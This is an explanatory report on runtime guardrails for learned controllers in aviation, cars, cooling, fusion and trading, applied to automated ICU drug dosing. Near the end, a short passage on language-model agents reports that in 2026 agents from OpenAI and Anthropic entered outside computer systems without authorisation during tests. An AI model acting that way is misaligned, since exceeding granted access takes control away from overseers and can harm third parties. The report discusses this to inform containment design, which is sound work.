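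The definition of S determines how early the monitor must switch to the backup. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. S therefore includes only states from which the backup can prevent a violation, now and later. The monitor has to switch before the vehicle leaves S, early enough to allow for delays and errors in the prediction.

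The backup also needs a safe place to end up. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't, so its backup may fly to a holding circle clear of obstacles. The monitor then has to predict the flight only as far as the circle.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a tight turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

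Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery maneuver now. When that path, plus a buffer, meets the terrain on the system's stored map, it takes over. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

The designers measured timing by the "time available", which is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various speeds and angles and started the recovery when they felt they had to. The designers decided from the results that a takeover with less than 1.5 seconds available would not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. The 2016 aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second, so it would have lost at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

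Auto GCAS must take control early enough to avoid the ground, but not so early that it overrides pilots who are flying low on purpose. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. Auto GCAS therefore has an off switch and a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. It does not act during landing or refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

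The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), but the counts are still fairly convincing because an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot is very likely to crash without intervention. They show that a late automatic takeover can work, but provide little evidence about learned controllers because the primary controller in these cases was a human.

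### A Simplex switch for norepinephrine

Much of this design would suit a dosing controller. A supervisor could switch from a learned policy to a simple backup rule, and it could ignore blood pressure readings while a nurse flushes the arterial line, much as Auto GCAS stays off during refuelling. Hospitals could also learn from the low ranking of "prevent collisions", since early insulin systems lost users by sounding too many alarms and exiting automatic mode too often.

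The timing is much harder to get right. Suppose a patient's blood pressure must not fall below 55, and a change in norepinephrine takes five minutes to work. If the pressure can fall by 2 points a minute, the backup has to act when it reaches 65, or 69 with a two-minute buffer. If it can fall by 6 points a minute, the backup has to act at 85, or 97 with the buffer. Many healthy people have a pressure below 97, so the backup would constantly take over from a controller that was working correctly.

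Engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls and where the ground is, but clinicians do not know in advance how fast a patient's blood pressure might fall. The same increase in norepinephrine may raise it by 15 mmHg in one patient and 3 mmHg in another, so a backup rule verified on one group of patients may fail on the next. Holding a dose constant can also become unsafe whenever the patient's condition changes, whereas an aircraft can circle safely until its fuel runs low.

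Backup rules can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. One design deals with the most critical threat first, so the aircraft may cross the boundary while climbing. For a patient with low blood pressure and fluid in the lungs, one backup rule might call for giving fluid and another might forbid it, so designers need to decide which rule takes priority before the system is used.

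### Standards for aircraft and their limits

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), sets out a runtime assurance architecture as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which developers establish a function's safety before use. ASTM also intends the architecture for commercial products whose makers did not follow traditional aerospace processes. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, explain the reasoning behind a revision of the standard. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

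Standards bodies are more restrictive about the learned software itself. SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly drafting *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of guidelines for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. The first issue covers only supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, and the models may not keep learning in use. It also goes no higher than assurance level C, the middle of five levels, so it excludes functions whose failure would be more serious. In August 2025, the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026. They left reinforcement learning for a second issue, and EUROCAE set a target of June 2027 for a report on what the guidelines lack for that method.

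A vasopressor policy trained by reinforcement learning would fall outside the first issue because of its training method, and probably also because of how severe a failure could be, since a wrong dose can kill.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further, but only in proposals. In June 2026, it released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. In November 2025, EASA separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act.

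In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It advises authorities to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The same question applies to a nurse expected to supervise several automatic pumps.

In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports on a three-year project that examined runtime assurance among other techniques. It recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. Hospitals can therefore take a well-developed design for the supervisor from aviation, but aviation does not yet have a settled way to approve the kind of policy that most sepsis researchers train.

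### Safety filters and control barrier functions

A Simplex switch does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. Robotics researchers often prefer a safety filter that corrects each action by as little as possible. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed a widely used method with cars in mind. The control barrier condition, in a common form, is

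dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x).

Here x is the state and h(x) is the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The margin would change at rate dh/dt under the chosen action u, and α is a positive constant. If α is 0.5 per second, the margin may shrink by at most half its current size per second. This limit tightens as the margin shrinks, so the margin never drops below zero.

When several actions satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's request, usually by minimising (u − u_des)². A request that already satisfies the condition passes through unchanged.

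Consider a car that is driving at a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the maximum braking, which gives 400/10 = 40 metres. If d is the distance to the wall, the margin is

h = d − v²/(2b).

The action u is the car's acceleration, with braking as a negative value. The margin then changes at the rate −v(1 + u/b), and the barrier condition becomes

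u ≤ b · (α·h/v − 1).

With α = 0.5, this gives the following limits at 20 metres per second:

| Distance to the wall (metres) | Margin h (metres) | Highest permitted acceleration (metres per second squared) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 80 | +5, speeding up |
| 80 | 40 | 0, constant speed |
| 60 | 20 | −2.5, moderate braking |
| 40 | 0 | −5, full braking |

If the controller outputs an acceleration of +1 when the car is 60 metres from the wall, the filter brakes at 2.5 instead. If the controller outputs braking at 4, the filter doesn't change the command. A Simplex switch would allow the acceleration and then brake at full force shortly before the margin ran out. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres before it slows, so full braking has to start 50 metres from the wall.

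The filter can also be left with no permitted action. At 30 metres and the same speed, the margin is −10 and the formula calls for braking at 6.25, which is more than the brakes can deliver. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study when safety conditions and physical limits conflict in this way. They derive tests that can rule out such conflicts in advance, but the tests are for systems with linear dynamics, which describe most patients poorly.

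An incorrect model can put the car in this position without warning. If the road is wet and the car can only brake at 3 m/s², its stopping distance is 67 metres. At a distance of 60 metres, a crash is already unavoidable, but the filter still calculates a margin of 20 metres.

### Filters for insulin and vasopressors

Insulin has something close to a stopping distance. Once a dose is in the body, nobody can take it back out, so the glucose will keep falling after the pump stops. A filter could define the margin as

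h = G − s · IOB − 70,

where G is the current glucose, s is the patient's insulin sensitivity, IOB is the insulin still active and 70 mg/dL is the lowest acceptable glucose. Suppose the glucose is 150, 1 unit is active and each unit lowers glucose by 40. The margin is 40, so the filter would permit one more unit at most. A patient with a glucose of 120 and 2 active units looks fine on the sensor but has a margin of −30 and needs to eat.

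The equivalent of a wet road is a day when the patient is more sensitive to insulin than usual. If each unit lowers glucose by 60 instead of 40, the extra unit that the filter allows the first patient brings glucose down to 30, which is dangerously low. Designers can plan for the highest plausible sensitivity, but the filter then withholds insulin from the same patient on ordinary days.

Proofs for machine safety filters depend on a limit to how far reality can depart from the model. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) guarantees that its filter keeps an industrial system within its constraints if outside disturbances are bounded. An engineer can estimate the strongest wind a robot will face, but there is no useful bound on how fast blood pressure can fall when a patient starts to bleed.

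A vasopressor filter also can't measure some of the patient state it needs. A car can measure its speed and distance, but a blood pressure monitor doesn't show how much of the pressure comes from the heart, the blood volume or the tightness of the vessels. Two patients with the same pressure of 65 mmHg may need opposite treatment. This again favours fixed dose limits, which need no measurement from the patient.

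When there are two treatments, the rule of choosing the closest action also requires clinicians to decide how a change in one compares with a change in the other. For example, if a controller requests an unsafe combination of fluid and norepinephrine, the filter has to choose between changing the fluid by 100 mL and changing the norepinephrine by 0.05.

A controller can keep each moment safe and still produce a poor result over a whole course of treatment. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this point about driving filters, which mostly check for collisions and other local dangers. The paper proposes also checking whether a command leaves enough budget to complete the route. A fluid controller could do the same. If the daily limit is 4 litres and the patient has received 3.5 by noon, a request for 250 mL is within the limit but uses half of what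 remains for the next twelve hours. The controller should alert staff at that point instead of waiting until the allowance is gone.

### Shielding

Shielding constrains a controller that picks from a list of actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield either removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses or replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model of the environment to calculate the risk of each action and lets designers set the threshold for blocking.

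The AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations would suit a shield, and the guideline filter that Zhang and Mi tested in a sepsis simulator is a simple example of one. A shield based on calculated risk is harder to build for patients. The 2026 shielding software was demonstrated in small grid worlds, where a program can generate an exact model from the game's rules. For patients, the probabilities have to be estimated from hospital records, and the AI Clinician's training set had only about ten observations for each combination of state and dose. Ten patients without a disaster are compatible with a true risk as high as 26%, so a shield that blocked every dose whose risk might exceed 1% would leave the controller almost no doses to choose from.

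### Operational design domains

Developers of automated cars also restrict the software to an operational design domain, the set of conditions they designed it for, such as certain streets, speeds, weather and times of day. A robotaxi might operate only on mapped city streets below 40 miles per hour and never in snow.

Such a domain is worth writing down for a dosing controller, because it turns a vague description of suitable patients into conditions that software or staff can check. An illustrative domain for norepinephrine might look like this:

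| Condition | How to check it |
| --- | --- |
| The latest arterial pressure reading is less than 10 seconds old | Software checks the time of the reading |
| The norepinephrine dose is at most 0.30 | The pump reports the dose |
| Nobody has changed another vasopressor in the last hour | The other pump reports it if connected, otherwise staff confirm |
| The patient is not bleeding | A clinician has to examine the patient |

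The last row shows the main difference from driving. A car can usually determine which street it is on and whether it is snowing, but a patient can start bleeding internally and leave the domain before any measurement changes. A robotaxi company can also suspend service until the snow stops. A patient in shock needs treatment in every condition, so someone else must take over the dosing whenever the patient leaves the domain.

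### The minimal risk condition and the Cruise collision

An automated car can reach a minimal risk condition, or safe stop, by stopping in its lane or by pulling over to the kerb. The first is quicker. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic but requires it to move further, and in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 an automated car badly injured someone while pulling over.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs a crash involving a driverless Cruise car. The car and a human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. The Nissan hit a pedestrian in its own lane, and the Cruise car's front wheel then ran over her, leaving her under the car. The Cruise car stopped, but a split second later it began to pull over because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

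The car dragged her 20 feet and came to rest with a rear wheel on her legs. It might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The pullover was a safety manoeuvre that would have been reasonable after a minor side impact, but it was dangerous here because the software had misdiagnosed the crash. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the software did not detect that the car was dragging the pedestrian, even though her legs were partly visible to one of its cameras. The article's suggestions include waiting for a remote operator's confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. It relies mainly on an investigation that Cruise commissioned and partly redacted, but the basic sequence of events is clear.

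Cruise suspended its driverless service within weeks, amid allegations that it had withheld crucial information from regulators. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. By 2025, however, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities.

A dosing device can make a similar mistake, as in the earlier example where the software misclassifies a haemorrhage as a sensor fault. If its fallback is to reduce norepinephrine gradually, it will withdraw the drug just as the patient needs more support. Designers should therefore test each fallback against the wrong diagnoses that could trigger it, as well as the faults it was meant for.

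Waiting for confirmation is harder to copy in clinical care. The Cruise car had already stopped, and staying there would have blocked a lane for a few minutes. But a pump keeps delivering a dose while it waits, and that dose may soon be wrong. A remote operator can look through the car's cameras, but a clinician who sees only the same false pressure reading as the controller may confirm the wrong action. The person confirming needs to be at the bedside or have another source of information.

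## How industrial plants, markets and software agents are constrained

In August 2018, Google announced that a learned controller was running the cooling in several of its data centres without staff approving each change. The job resembles automatic dosing in some ways. The controller adjusts the equipment every five minutes, as often as many insulin systems adjust the dose, and it cannot handle a fault by switching off the cooling, because the servers keep producing heat.

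### Google's data-centre cooling

The controller began in 2016 as an advisory system that recommended settings for data-centre staff to accept or reject. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), this cut cooling energy by around 40%. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that staff found the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out, and asked for the same savings without the manual work. Clinicians who had to approve every dose would have the same problem. Google dropped the approval step and relied on other guardrails.

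Neural networks predict how each combination of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software also estimates its confidence in each action and discards those with low confidence. Because this check rejects individual actions, the controller can usually pick another one without calling a person.

The software then checks the remaining actions against a list of safety limits set by the data centre's operators. The controller runs in the cloud, and a separate control system at the data centre checks every instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. An error in the cloud software therefore can't remove the local limits, just as an error in OpenAPS can't raise an insulin pump's own maximum.

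If the controller violates a safety limit anyway, the system switches automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Operators can also leave automatic mode at any time, and the industry's ordinary rules then take over. Switching only after a violation is reasonable if the temperature changes slowly, but it could be too late with norepinephrine.

When automatic control began, the cooling system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than it had historically. Nine months later the saving was about 30%. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the growth in training examples, from about 12 million to over 80 million.

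DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, deliberately kept the controller within a narrower operating range than it might have used. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings but do not say how much. The gap between the earlier 40% and the later 30% may not measure this loss, because the two figures may not share a baseline. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings of this kind are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve. DeepMind planned to widen the range as the technology matured, a plan similar to the staged release described earlier for norepinephrine.

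The developers wrote this account themselves and did not report how often each guardrail acted. It is good evidence that such an arrangement can run for months and save energy, but weaker evidence that all eight safety mechanisms they list are necessary.

### Tests in two commercial buildings

DeepMind and Google later published much more detail about a controller whose algorithm they describe as similar to the one in Google's data centres. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested it with the equipment company Trane at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the Trane system as reinforcement learning but does not count Google's own system without a public primary source to confirm it. Both systems learned from data what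 their actions would do, so the label matters little here.

The Trane controller had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 limits on later sensor readings. It generated about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied the limits on settings. An ensemble of networks then predicted the energy use and sensor readings that each action would produce. For a reading with an upper limit u, an action stayed in consideration only if

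μ + α·σ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread among the networks and α sets how cautious the rule is.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 50 °F and α is 1, so the rule adds the full spread to the predicted temperature. An action with a prediction of 48 °F and a spread of 0.5 °F passes because the sum is 48.5 °F. An action with a prediction of 47 °F and a spread of 4 °F fails because the sum is 51 °F. The rule combines a limit with a confidence gate. A dosing controller could use it to reject doses whose predicted effect on blood pressure is acceptable on average but very uncertain.

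When no action was safe, the controller returned control to the building's existing rules. Otherwise, it usually chose the safe action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. Occasionally it favoured an action because its effect was uncertain, to learn from the result.

These experiments were important because the existing rules had used many of the same settings throughout the old records. Networks trained on those records often learned to ignore the settings and predict from the other measurements alone, so their predictions matched the records well but were of little use for choosing an action. The team favoured data from the controller's own operation and retrained it every day. A sepsis policy trained only on past records has no data from its own operation, so it cannot be corrected this way.

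Writing down the limits was also difficult. Facility managers could recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to list every constraint precisely. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action. Others were so tight that the existing rules also violated them, and the team had to revise the limits with Trane.

Clinicians could easily set limits that conflict. Suppose a patient's drugs need at least 50 mL of fluid per hour to carry them, and the daily fluid limit is 1 litre. Each limit looks reasonable on its own, but after 20 hours at the minimum rate the controller has no permitted setting. Developers should search for such conflicts before using a controller on patients.

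To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between the learned controller and the existing rules for three months at each site. They left out the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and demand. This design is stronger than Google's comparison with past performance. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the campus and 13% less at the other building, and it kept to the sensor limits about as often as the existing rules did.

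The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment was running near its maximum and the controller had few choices. Luo and colleagues could not test the controller with individual safeguards removed, so how much the safeguards reduced the savings is unknown here as well.

### Plasma control in fusion experiments

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold extremely hot plasma. Tall plasmas perform better but are unstable, because any vertical movement grows unless magnetic coils push back. At EXL-50U, a tokamak in China, 95 of 251 recent discharges ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Vertical movement caused 77% of these disruptions.

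In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to set the voltage of the coil that controls vertical position. They mapped its output to a range of −180 to +180 volts, so it cannot command a voltage outside those limits. They also allowed it to act only during a preset window in each discharge, after which the standard controller took over again.

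The learned controller kept the plasma stable while it was in control in more than ten discharges. For seven of them, the team compared 100 milliseconds of standard PID control with the next 100 milliseconds of learned control. The average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres with either controller, and the learned one used less voltage in all seven. The standard controller always ran first, so changes in the plasma could have affected the comparison.

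In one discharge, the window continued into the phase when the plasma current was falling, and the learned controller's tracking became visibly worse, an example of distribution shift within a fifth of a second. Engineers can avoid this by ending the window earlier because they schedule the fall in current, whereas clinicians cannot schedule when a patient starts to bleed.

In simulation, adding a hand-designed integral term, like the one in a PID controller, reduced the learned controller's time-weighted error from 14.1 to 3.1, compared with 6.7 for PID alone. A dosing policy that settles slightly off its target might benefit from the same addition, though the term would need protection against integral windup.

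DIII-D, an American tokamak, also uses range and step limits. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes software that runs several learned controllers and applies final minimum and maximum values to gas valves and heating power. One controller is also limited in how fast it can change the power of the particle beams that heat the plasma. Lower levels of the control system repeat many of these limits.

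If an essential measurement is missing or invalid, the DIII-D controller sends no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, the software blocks both and informs the operators. Rothstein and colleagues concede that inaction can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest a planned shutdown of the plasma as a future alternative. Blocking both commands could be just as risky for a patient in shock if one controller requested more norepinephrine and another requested less.

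Fusion researchers can also test a controller at a time when failure would do little harm. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tried their controller at the end of discharges so that it would not disturb other experiments. In an early test with more heating than in the reference case, it held the plasma's centre in place while the outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. Similarly, a patient's blood pressure can stay steady while their condition worsens. The team later kept the overall error in shape within 1.5 centimetres using controllers trained differently.

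A controller can stay within the limit on each coil and still use coils it should not. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave and colleagues, 2022) introduced a learned controller that, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), used coils meant for a different purpose. The researchers removed those coils from its available actions and retrained it. The same remedy would work for a dosing policy that overuses a second drug, as one of Zou and colleagues' policies did with vasopressin.

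Simulation can show where a controller is likely to fail. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) tested a controller in 1,024 simulated start-ups with different targets. The controller formed the required plasma configuration in 86% of them and still had it at the end in 58%. For the highest range of target currents, only 28% succeeded to the end, possibly because some of those targets are physically unachievable. The team could then draw a simple boundary between targets likely to succeed and those likely to fail. The same method would be a good way to define the operating domain of a dosing controller, if simulated patients were realistic enough.

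### Trading limits and Knight Capital

Trading programs can send more than a thousand orders a second, so brokers have to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires such checks. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, the checks must deal with erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit and capital thresholds. Like a cumulative dose limit for a drug, a capital threshold restricts total exposure however small each order is.

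Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all shares on American exchanges for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except near the end of the day. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Single shares have price bands based on their recent average price, and trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of its band. The pauses give people time to find out whether the cause is real news or a faulty program.

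Knight Capital, an American broker, had no effective cut-off when its order-routing software failed on 1 August 2012. The software was not a learned system. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that a coding defect left the software unable to recognise when it had filled an order. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

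By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. It lost over $460 million on these positions. Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that its shares fell by three quarters within two days after the problem was traced to Knight.

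Knight had a tool for monitoring risk and had set capital thresholds. However, Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that the tool was not connected to order entry, so exceeding a threshold did not stop the orders. The software kept trading while staff looked for the fault. Internal emails before the failure had also given Knight a chance to fix the error, but they were not designed as alerts.

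A connected limit of $200 million might have stopped Knight's orders after about 80 seconds. This rough estimate assumes that the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate of about $148 million a minute. At the same rate of loss per dollar of stock, Knight would have lost around $14 million.

The SEC (2013) found that Knight's safeguards and its reviews of how well its controls worked were inadequate. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the market access rule. Hospitals should therefore test a supervisor's cut-off on the actual equipment, for example by requesting a dose above the limit and checking that the pump refuses it. Knight could have stopped every order at once, but a cut-off for norepinephrine also needs a fallback dose.

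### Permissions for language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by writing text, running code and using other software. No single numerical limit can separate a safe email or program from a harmful one, so developers restrict what the agent can reach. Permissions determine which files, accounts and tools it can use, isolation keeps it in a separate computing environment, and monitoring software records its actions and can stop it. Developers can also require a person to approve certain actions, such as payments. These measures can fail. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their agents entered outside computer systems without authorisation during tests. A dosing controller is much easier to contain if its only output is a rate for one pump. Even if a hospital used a language model to choose the rate, a supervisor could accept only a number and apply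 the usual limits to it.

### How the domains compare

The table includes the nearest equivalent where a field has no exact counterpart to a guardrail.

| Domain | Range limits | Step limits | Confidence gates | Fallback | Human oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care drugs (learned controllers mostly in research) | Minimum and maximum dose | Maximum change per interval, which can delay urgent treatment | Tested in simulation and on past records | Often hold the dose and call staff | Clinicians approve doses or set targets and limits |
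| Automated insulin | Maximum basal rate and active insulin | Maximum size of each small bolus | Checks for missing or invalid readings | Scheduled basal rate | Users choose settings and can take over |
| Aircraft | Minimum height and forbidden areas | Uncommon in a Simplex switch, which replaces the whole command | Monitor predicts danger | Simple backup controller | Pilot can switch the protection off |
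| Cars and robots | Approved speeds, places and conditions | Safety filter restricts acceleration | Checks that conditions remain suitable | Safe stop | Remote or on-site staff can assist |
| Industrial cooling | Limits on equipment settings and sensor readings | Smooth transfer to the backup | Discard uncertain actions | Existing control rules | Operators set limits and can take over |
| Fusion plasma | Minimum and maximum voltage or power | Maximum rate of change in beam power | No command when a measurement is invalid | Standard controller or no new command | Staff choose when the controller acts and review the results |
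| Markets | Credit and capital thresholds | Price bands around a recent average | Checks for erroneous and duplicate orders | Block orders or halt trading | Staff set thresholds and monitor trading |
| Language-model agents | Permissions and spending limits | Limits on time or number of actions | Ask a person about doubtful actions | Stop the agent | People approve some actions and monitor others |

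Range limits are common because they take little effort to implement and don't require a model of the system. The other guardrails are harder to transfer between fields.

Some mistakes in industry and finance are easier to reverse than mistakes in patient care. If a building's cooling water gets too warm, the controller can usually cool it again, and the Trane project accepted a few violations of its sensor limits. Knight's losses nearly ruined the company, but other firms could replace the money. Norepinephrine wears off within minutes, but organ injury from low blood pressure may be permanent. A limit on blood pressure therefore needs a wider safety margin than a limit on water temperature.

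These controllers also differ in how much is known about the system they control. Fusion engineers have physical equations and simulators that they can check against each discharge. The Trane team had no accurate simulator, but their controller stayed with the same equipment and collected about 300 new examples a day. A dosing controller starts with a new patient each time. With a decision every four hours, a three-day stay provides only 18 examples, and the patient's condition may change several times during the stay. The controller therefore has to rely mostly on data from other patients.

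What people can do to oversee a controller depends on how much time they have to act. The DIII-D plasma shape controller sends a command every 250 microseconds, so staff can only set limits beforehand and review the results afterwards. Trading is also too fast for a person to approve each order. In intensive care, a nurse often has a few minutes to respond to an alarm, so human oversight is more useful there than in plasma control or trading, even when approving every dose would take too long.

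Hospitals have much less freedom to experiment than engineers do. The cooling controller could try uncertain settings, and the team could alternate daily between the controller and the old rules. Fusion researchers kept working on a machine that lost the plasma in 38% of its discharges. No ethics committee would accept that rate of serious failure in patients. A hospital that randomised only between nearly equal doses, as suggested earlier, would learn far more slowly than an engineer who can test widely different settings.

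Stopping the system is safest in markets and software. A trading halt can trap investors who need to sell, but it gives everyone time to check what happened, and developers can usually stop an agent without hurting anyone. A sudden loss of plasma can damage a tokamak, so engineers may need a controlled shutdown. Data center cooling and treatment for shock both have to continue. Google's operators could return to control rules that already worked. A hospital has a comparable fallback only if its nurses still adjust the drug themselves often enough to stay skilled, or if it has a simple, tested controller ready to take over.
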